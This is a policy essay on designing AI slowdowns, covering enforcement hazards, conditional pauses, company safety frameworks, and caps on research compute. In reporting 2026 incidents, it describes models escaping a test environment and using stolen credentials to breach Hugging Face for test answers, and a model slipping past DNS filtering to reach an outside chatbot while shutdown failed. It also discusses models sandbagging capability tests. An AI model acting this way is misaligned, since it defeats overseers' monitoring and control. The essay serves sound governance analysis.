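# Designing AI slowdowns that need little coercive enforcement

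## Why enforcing an AI slowdown can itself be dangerous

An AI slowdown is a deliberate effort to make AI systems gain new abilities later than they would if developers raced. Its supporters point out that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably do what people intend, and that the research that might solve this problem takes time. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, presented the argument in its simplest form in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint" (slowing or steering AI development). Carlsmith argues that if developers at some stage need more time than the race leaves them, and nobody slows the race, the next systems they build could kill or disempower everyone.

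People who accept that argument still disagree about how to carry out a slowdown. It has to restrain companies and governments that expect large gains from continuing. Some might slow down voluntarily, but forcing the others would take inspectors, penalties and perhaps weapons, and those means can cause catastrophes too. An enforcement hazard is a serious danger created by making people or states comply with a slowdown, as distinct from the losses from the delay itself.

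### What a slowdown would slow

Computing power is easier for outsiders to see than anything else that sets the pace of AI. Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs need big data centres full of specialised chips, and the supply of those chips depends on a few firms, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

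Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, also matters because it lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Carlsmith relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. These methods come from capabilities research, which is all the work that makes AI systems more capable, including experiments, data generation and training. That research needs both skilled people and chips for experiments, so the inputs are hard to separate.

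AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Code shipped is a crude measure of research speed, but it is clear enough that research is speeding up. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that results from AI systems doing AI research. Fist and Khan, of the US think tank Institute for Progress, worry that automated research would cut the time defenders have to prepare. Models can already design working viral genomes, and protection against an engineered virus might take far longer to build than the virus. They also fear that models would improve faster than companies' ways of monitoring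 them, and that a company keeping its best models to itself could gain a dangerous amount of power.

The terms for slowing AI development are used loosely, but they mean different things. A pause temporarily stops some kind of development, usually the training of more powerful models. A conditional pause starts once developers reach a stated danger threshold and ends when they meet stated safety conditions. Pacing means choosing how fast capabilities advance without stopping them. One way to do this is a compute cap, which limits the computing power for one training run or for all of a company's capabilities research.

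An enforced halt is a worldwide prohibition on more capable AI, which governments would back with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force or sabotage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including limits on computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that governance research should mainly aim to give humanity the ability to restrict dangerous AI, up to a full halt. MIRI researchers have also drafted an international agreement for a halt. Soft measures rely instead on consent, ordinary domestic law or technical limits, without military force, sabotage or mass surveillance. The technical limits include chip-level mechanisms, which are features of an AI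 chip or its surrounding equipment that report or restrict how people use the chip.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The first widely known call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not ban AI research in general or products already on the market.

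The leading laboratories kept training. One of their objections concerned how the extra time would be used. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, still held that the 2023 proposal had made little sense, comparing the study of advanced AI's dangers on the models of that time to the study of human psychology on bacteria. By September 2026, Amodei thought differently about slowing down, because current models show enough of the worrying behaviour to be worth studying and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. Amodei thought an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk.

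On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 names on the first day, and the number later passed 1,300. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They said they lacked that option because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

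A security incident had heightened concern. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and used stolen credentials to breach the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test they were taking. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the AI workers had, calling on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026).

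Between 2023 and 2026, the demand changed from an immediate stop, which outsiders wanted, to a means of slowing down that insiders wanted somebody to build. Both need a way to make sure that others slow down too, which is the purpose of enforcement.

### How enforcement can cause harm

The gravest danger of enforcement is war over data centres. Inspectors can count chips and check that machines stand idle, but only while the host government lets them in. If that government expels them and starts building again, the other parties come under pressure to attack the data centre with malware or missiles, because protests and sanctions work slowly and they fear that a decisive AI system is months away. The state they attack must then decide whether to retaliate. Carlsmith accepts that even a cooperative agreement may need the threat of such attacks, since it gives each side some reason to trust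 the other, and mentions the idea of deliberately building approved data centres where rivals could strike them. But Carlsmith warns that the more a regime relies on force, the greater the chance of a war between great powers, perhaps with new AI-powered weapons, that could itself put humanity's future at risk.

Enforcing a slowdown could also lead to mass surveillance, because computing power is only one input to AI progress and the others are easier to hide. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Carlsmith, who makes this calculation, expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though automated research could speed it up. Either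 way, an enforcer who wants a halt to last for decades must eventually monitor people and ideas as well as buildings. Carlsmith thinks the system needed to be highly confident that no illicit project exists anywhere would be much scarier than the one needed to govern chips.

An apparatus for enforcing a pause could outlive its purpose. One way a pause can backfire, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is that a strong control apparatus pushes the future in a totalitarian direction. Officials who can see what every programmer is working on can also see much else, and they have a reason to keep looking for as long as the prohibition lasts. It may last longer than planned, because, as Bostrom points out, decision-makers may reach the date for resuming, think "not today", and reason the same way at each new date.

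Enforcement can also concentrate power in the enforcer. To hold back the strongest states and companies, an enforcer has to be stronger than they are. One country might build overwhelming military superiority, possibly with the AI it forbids to others, or several countries might merge their AI work into a single project. Either way, a small group controls the most capable systems and decides who may build others, and few outsiders could resist if the group abused that control.

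A ban can also drive developers who still want to build underground or abroad, moving dangerous work to less scrupulous organisations or less cooperative states. If the rules exempt national security, as governments will be tempted to insist, the work moves into the military. Bostrom expects more attention there to destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, a higher risk of AI-assisted coups, and perhaps less competent safety work. Unlike the other hazards, this one persists under light enforcement, because a voluntary limit that only careful companies accept also leaves frontier development to careless ones.

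Last, suspicion alone can start a conflict. A breakout is a party's attempt to gain a decisive lead by violating an agreement, secretly or openly. Each party knows the others have a motive for one, and none can prove that it has no hidden laboratory. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective verification. A state that remembers this may read ambiguous evidence as cheating, and may start its own secret programme or threaten the suspect. Even a false accusation can lead to the same attacks on data centres as a real violation would.

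### Harms that do not come from enforcement

Delaying AI would do some harm even if everyone complied willingly, so that harm is not a danger of enforcement. About 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom notes, and safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might have cured many of them. A pause also leaves the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, and to pandemics or wars that better systems could have helped prevent. Bostrom's timing model, which counts only the interests of people now alive, mostly favours short pauses late in development. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and concludes that a perfectly coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for several years.

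An overhang would also remain, meaning a stock of unused chips or methods that builds up during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump when the slowdown ends or breaks down. If chipmakers and theorists keep working while training stops, AI may later advance more abruptly than it would have at a steady pace, and society will have had no experience with the intermediate systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern those models.

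Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire has fourteen entries, and by my count only four mainly involve enforcement or evasion: work that moves elsewhere, the military exemption, cheating and the accusations it provokes, and the control apparatus. Many of the others are political. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. Hasty regulation can become box-ticking that slows useful products without addressing the real dangers. Campaigners may intensify the race by drawing governments' attention to the strategic value of AI, or provoke AI companies into uniting against safety researchers, and a few activists may turn violent. A pause might cause a recession that makes people more inclined to fight over existing resources. A brief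 moratorium can also become a permanent ban.

Soft measures avoid few of these political risks. However, Bostrom attaches no probabilities to the risks he lists, and he acknowledges that calls for a pause can do some good even when they fail, for instance by drawing money into safety research. His list can help designers decide what a slowdown should guard against, but it doesn't show that pausing is worse than racing.

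### Three kinds of pause

How much enforcement a pause needs depends largely on who is pausing. In Bostrom's mildest case, a developer reaches the threshold of human-level general AI before its competitors and uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no regulator or inspectors and avoids almost all the hazards of enforcement. The pause is also unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up, though a competitor convinced by the case for caution might stop too. However, this option requires a lead, and Bostrom thought it unclear in 2026 who was ahead and estimated any lead at a few months.

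A government moratorium can last longer, which means it can also last too long. It raises the risks of bureaucracy, a shift into military work and a "self-coup", in which sitting leaders use AI to seize more power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is easier to lift if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a mass movement against AI. A government could instead allow development whenever a company meets safety standards, which Bostrom finds better in theory but hard to specify precisely enough.

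An internationally agreed prohibition may avoid the militarisation and self-coups that a national moratorium invites, if it covers everyone, has good verification and allows no military exemption. But it makes permanent relinquishment more likely, because development could not continue anywhere, and the enforcement regime might itself grow into something like a global totalitarian system. With looser enforcement, development continues in states that refused to join or signatories that cheat. Bostrom does see room for a smaller measure. If US and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

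### One actor or many

Carlsmith sorts the options by whether a developer can act alone. Individual restraint includes using up a lead, as in Bostrom's first case, and dropping out of the race altogether, even if that means falling behind. A company that drops out can still publish safety research for the others. Since nobody has to control anybody else, individual restraint creates little pressure to centralise power, but the developers who stay in the race still pose the risk. Collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of an agreement, a regulator or pressure on one another, addresses that problem but brings the hazards of enforcement.

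Among forms of collective restraint, Carlsmith is much less worried about domestic regulation than about international control. A national regulator can require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated step, and can refuse permission without owning any AI. Similarly, the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them, and manufacturers still compete. This separation between regulator and developer breaks down between rival states. To judge an American safety case, an international body might need to see the company's most sensitive methods, and the US government would assume that any Chinese staff would pass them to China. China would have the same fear about American staff reviewing its systems. The obvious alternatives are for the leading country to give away its secrets, for everyone to work in one joint project,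 or for one dominant country to decide alone. The last two would give the same group the power to approve AI and the power to use it, which is Carlsmith's most prominent concern about capability restraint.

Bostrom is more nervous about national governments than Carlsmith is, and I think the military exemption explains most of the difference. A government that bans civilian development while its armed forces continue gains a great deal of power over AI itself, whereas a regulator that only says yes or no to private companies gains little. Carlsmith also acknowledges that unrestrained development can concentrate power, in companies as well as states, and that a slower pace might give societies time to build checks against it. Independent oversight bodies and expiry clauses would also help.

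These distinctions raise four questions about any proposal for slowing AI. Does it require compliance from one company, all the companies in a country, or every state? What must be monitored, given that a data centre is far easier to find than an algorithm? What happens to a violator? How much of the risk does the measure remove if it works?

A recent example shows the trade-off between how little enforcement a slowdown needs and how much risk it removes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI. This is a very short deployment lag, a rule that keeps new models out of AI research for some time after training, usually months. Only Anthropic has to comply, so an observer would need to see only how one company uses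 its own models. A breach would do some damage to the company's reputation but would give no one a reason to use force. However, the wait delays Anthropic by at most two weeks per model and does not bind its competitors. An enforced halt would remove far more of the risk if it held, but to make it hold, governments would have to watch every large data centre in the world and be ready to use force against a state that refused.

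## Pausing only when a model crosses a danger threshold

Under a conditional pause, developers keep working and test their models as they go, pausing only if a model reaches the danger threshold. If none does, the arrangement requires little of them beyond the testing.

In 2023, during the debate over the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause, supporters of danger thresholds argued for pausing only when a model crossed one. One example was autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto new computers and keep running without human help. A company would pause if its model could do, say, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, and would resume only after showing that the associated dangers would not result from this ability.

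Pausing only at a danger threshold is attractive mainly for political reasons. People who think catastrophe unlikely and people who expect it within a few years can both agree that nobody should build a system once there is good evidence that it is very dangerous. Sceptics can accept the rule expecting that the pause will never begin. The rule also doesn't require anyone to stop what they are already doing, so it should meet less resistance than a ban on current work. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that AI laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Respondents probably agreed partly because each could imagine a different threshold for "sufficiently".

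Waiting may also make the pause more useful. Safety researchers would spend it studying dangerous models, which answers Amodei's complaint that they could learn too little from the models of 2023. Clear evidence of danger should make governments and the public willing to pause for longer. Supporters in 2023 also expected a smaller overhang, partly because of an assumption that now looks mistaken, that AI progress would have slowed by the time a pause began.

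The rule also states in advance what ends the pause. A test that a developer can pass makes it harder for officials to keep delaying the restart, which Bostrom fears they would do. It should also shorten the period in which anyone has to check that data centres are idle, which would limit the enforcement hazards.

An unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game than a conditional one, and nobody can miss when it should start. The success of a conditional pause depends almost entirely on whether the threshold is in the right place and whether anyone notices when a model crosses it.

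### How several developers could pause together

If only the company that finds a dangerous capability pauses, its rivals may soon train models that have it. In a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme for getting the rivals to pause too.

Under this approach, developers or outside testers first check frontier models, meaning those close to or beyond the most capable existing ones, for abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, manipulating people or developing biological weapons. If a model crosses the danger threshold, its developer stops training that model and similar ones, does not release them, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model that anyone can download, so participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models (the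 numbers that training produces) to themselves.

In the third step, the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. In the fourth, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. In the fifth, developers resume work when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the danger threshold, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

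They leave two large gaps. They do not say where to set the danger threshold, only that it should be high, because pausing is so intrusive, yet low enough to catch every model that could do severe harm. They also do not define a "similar" model, though they mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. A narrow definition would let most rivals carry on, and a broad one could stop the whole industry because of one company's mistake.

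The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a reluctant company stop.

| Version | What commits a developer | Who checks | What a violator faces | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, or a public statement | Whistleblowers and the public | Bad publicity | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
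| Mutual auditor | A contract with a shared auditor | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract | The auditor |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

Even the most coercive version of this kind of pause relies on investigators and fines, which governments already use on banks and drug companies. None of the versions involve force, but they also can't be enforced against a foreign developer who refuses to take part.

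Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions to voluntary pausing, because commercial pressure can outweigh bad publicity and a single company that stays out might cause severe harm. A contract is better, but a company can break it and pay the penalty. The parties could tie penalties to revenue to make that unattractive. Cloud providers could also write pauses into their terms of service and cut off a violator's computing power. That would be a strong sanction without state involvement, but it would not affect a company that owns its data centres.

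Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor is close to the best compromise between what society needs and what companies might accept. One organisation would apply the same tests to every company and tell the others when a model fails. Companies would have to trust it with decisions worth billions of dollars. Some would also have reasons to abuse the arrangement, since a company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to hold back its rivals. In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want governments to require pausing by law.

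Competition law is an obstacle because both the US and the EU forbid agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a joint promise to stop developing products could look like one. Companies might avoid the problem by committing independently or by letting an auditor pass on the news of a failed test. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. By later that month, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A purely voluntary agreement may therefore need government help, if only an assurance that it is legal.

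### Tests, incidents and risk limits

A failed capability test is one possible trigger for a pause. It can come before any harm, but testers have to know what to look for.

An incident can also start a pause, because people no longer need to argue about whether the failure is possible. In July 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new tests from what it learned. That was a good use of an incident, but relying on incidents works only if people can recover from the first serious failure.

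The third kind of trigger is a limit on assessed risk. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes this as the last and most demanding of four options for US regulation. The government would set the limit, for example at less than 1% existential risk per month, and outside assessors would judge from each company's safety case whether it stayed within it. A company that exceeded the limit would have to change what it was doing or stop.

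A risk limit would reward companies for making models safer, which a capability threshold doesn't do if the models remain just as capable. Rivals would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, because this would lower every company's assessed risk. Companies could also keep advancing whenever they had a strong safety case.

Under the example limit, a company could run a 1% risk of existential catastrophe every month, which adds up to about an 11% chance within a year. Three such companies would together reach about 30% if their risks were independent. Lifland and colleagues offer the 1% figure only as an illustration, and a government could choose a lower one. But there is no record of past catastrophes to help assessors tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, so two honest assessors could differ by more than the limit itself. Lifland and colleagues accept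 that the judgement is subjective, and that an incompetent or malicious government could therefore misuse a risk limit more easily than their simpler proposals. One such proposal is a deployment lag of perhaps nine months, which an auditor could check without estimating risk.

### What the companies promised

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will put in place once a model has those capabilities. These were the first conditional pauses anyone adopted, and they were voluntary.

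Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

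Anthropic loosened the details well before it changed the promise itself. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of well. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each danger level before its models reached the level below. The company had sensible reasons for these changes, since good tests go out of date within months, but the changes left outsiders with less to check.

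In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

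Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay development depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the rivals with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise for the case that worries people most, in which a careless rival is close behind, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. If it goes ahead mainly because its models add little to the danger that rivals already create, it has to publish a comparison with those rivals, and its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust,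 have to approve the risk report.

The threshold for these commitments is also high. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, so that two years of progress fit into one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if overall progress stays steady, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's clearest promises to delay therefore take effect at about the point where an intelligence explosion might begin, and they lapse if the company loses its lead.

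People still argue about whether the old policy was a binding promise. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that Anthropic had made it easy to get that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said so explicitly more than a dozen times. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such commitment worthless. The earlier versions' wording mostly supports the critics. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly, and it wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, had not yet arisen. But a promise to pause offers little protection in a close race if the company can withdraw it when rivals get close.

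OpenAI had made a similar exception earlier. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In 2026 OpenAI added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models under the EU's AI Act, and kept the older document for practices that go beyond the law. That August it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that companies should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Full safety cases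 are still an aspiration for OpenAI.

Alaga and Schuett noted in 2023 that Google DeepMind's published approach to dangerous capabilities contained no thresholds and no explicit commitment to pause. The company added capability thresholds in its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, but warned in the February 2025 revision that its adoption of the framework's protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in.

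So all three companies have made their restraint depend partly on what their rivals do. This is evidence against relying on separate company promises, but it also suggests that a shared trigger, like the one Alaga and Schuett proposed, could get more restraint from the same companies.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

The most informative cases of a company stopping work in the middle of the race came from OpenAI. In the first, it stopped because of the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework.

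OpenAI responded to the break-in by halting uses of frontier models in its research clusters that let a model run code or use tools that could reach the internet (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August.

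OpenAI examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Work that involved Astra had to move into more strongly isolated systems, and safety research moved first. For the largest run, the company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller experiments. It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If the monitoring raised its most serious kind of alert and staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the activity.

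On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the August rule applied to this alert, the staff exceeded its time limit by about two hours.

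The second pause covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company said work would resume after it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It abandoned training the model that had escaped and planned a new run. OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

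These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work without an inspector or a law forcing it to. OpenAI made real sacrifices and reported the failures in unusual detail. Yet each pause of training lasted two weeks or less, and no rival joined in. By 11 September, less than a month after announcing the first pause, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold beforehand, but it didn't work out many of the security requirements for resuming until the pause had begun. The pauses gave engineers time to repair insecure systems but were far too short for the slower research into making very capable models trustworthy.

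### Finding the danger too late

In both the July and September cases, OpenAI discovered the problem while a model was already misbehaving. Tests before release come too late for a model that can cause harm during training or while only staff have access to it.

The usual reply is to add a safety margin by setting the trigger well below the level of real danger. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in methods. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold margin would give about ten months' warning, and at double that pace it would give about five. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large it should be. That uncertainty seems to me a reason to widen the margin rather than drop it. But a larger margin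 would also cause more pauses over harmless models, which would somewhat weaken the broad agreement that makes conditional pauses attractive.

Another reply is to use automatic triggers, which leave a company no time to talk itself out of stopping. The September failure shows that these triggers also need regular testing. OpenAI has since rebuilt its controls. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Automatic triggers can work for events that a machine can recognise, such as a forbidden connection, but no comparable trigger exists for judging that a model has become too good at designing weapons.

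### Models that recognise tests, and companies that mark their own

A model triggers a pause by doing well on a test of dangerous capabilities, so a model that recognises the test could avoid the pause by doing badly on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, which may make much of the key evidence about very capable systems suspect.

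Developers can also distort results by training models to pass. Alaga and Schuett suggest private test questions, undisclosed methods and long evaluations in which people take part. These measures work better against a company preparing for a test than against a model that realizes it is being tested. Watching the model's internal activity as well as its answers, as OpenAI's new monitoring does, may help. Later stages of that monitoring also read the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found this reasoning an unreliable guide to a model's motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make hidden intentions less likely.

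Even when a test is run honestly, someone has to act on the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company's policy guarantees a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time. A yearly outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusion. OpenAI likewise decided for itself when its pauses should end.

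An independent auditor would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, and Anthropic itself writes that outside bodies should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments. The auditor would have to check that the model it tested is the one people use. Outside testers examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. A company could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the tested model, and the data centre could check that the model it runs matches that fingerprint, though frequent updates would require frequent retesting.

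### When would the pause end?

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed building the means for a credible slowdown. Several leading laboratories in several countries would agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said the parties would have to agree beforehand on when a pause starts and ends and who rules on disputes, but it did not propose how to settle any of these questions.

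In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, objects that such a pause merely defers the problem. Hahn asks what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, how well people would need to understand a model's inner workings, and who would verify it. Hahn also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing a few days before, and thinks that rules built around the preferences of leading companies need extra scrutiny.

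The objection is a little unfair to Anthropic, which wanted the option of a pause and planned to discuss the open questions with others, but it is still a serious objection to any pause that someone might actually start. OpenAI could state its conditions in September because the problem was narrow. It had to close a gap in a filter and show that attackers could not get through. Not knowing whether a model shares our goals is a much broader reason to pause, and nobody has a test that would settle it. A harder set of tests, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, would at least give developers a target. Alaga and Schuett admit that someone would still need discretion to judge each case.

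A risk limit makes it simpler to decide when to end a pause, because the same number is used to start and end it, but people would then argue over the assessors' estimates. A government could also set an expiry date, so that the pause would end unless the government publicly decided to renew it. That would make an accidental permanent ban less likely, but development might resume before the problem is solved.

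Even if both sides agreed on all these conditions, each would still need to know whether the other had kept to them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* accepts that a conditional, coordinated slowdown is the most thoughtful version of the pause, but asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. A government would need to know that a rival's laboratory had tested its models honestly, reported a failure and then stopped. Honest testing and reporting are much harder to see from outside than an idle data centre.

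## Voluntary limits on the computing power used for AI research

A company can also slow down by limiting the computing power it uses to make its models more capable. An auditor would count hours of chip time instead of judging how dangerous a model is, and the limit would still apply if a model did badly on a test. The limit would apply from the first day, so nobody would have to notice when a model crosses a danger threshold. But companies would also give up progress from the first day, before anyone has shown that their next model would be dangerous.

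Early proposals limited the computing power used in individual training runs. Several recent ones cap it for all capabilities research, because a company that may not train a larger model can still use its chips to find better training methods.

### Why the cap moved from training runs to research

According to Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the final training runs that produce new models account for only about 10% of companies' research and development compute. Most algorithmic progress comes from the other 90%, which goes to experiments, artificial training data and similar work. Calero warns that the 10% figure rests on an estimate for one laboratory in one year, plus some evidence from smaller Chinese companies. But even if the true share were three times as large, a cap on training runs would not cover most research.

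Chips and methods would keep improving during a six-month ban on the largest training runs, creating an overhang. Once the ban ended, capabilities would grow faster and make up part of the lost time, partly because better returns would attract extra investment. Calero adds that a delay is most useful in a "critical window", when models are close enough to a dangerous ability for researchers to learn a lot about it but do not yet have it. A ban that ends before this window opens does not lengthen it, and the catch-up growth may even shorten it.

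Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that China could steal the methods that accumulate unused while training is paused, or that these methods could spread to other developers. Lifland therefore wants to slow research as well as training.

A cap on training runs slows research a little, because some discoveries need large-scale training. Calero's example is reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning would not have worked well on a model as small as GPT-2, no matter how many experiments researchers had run.

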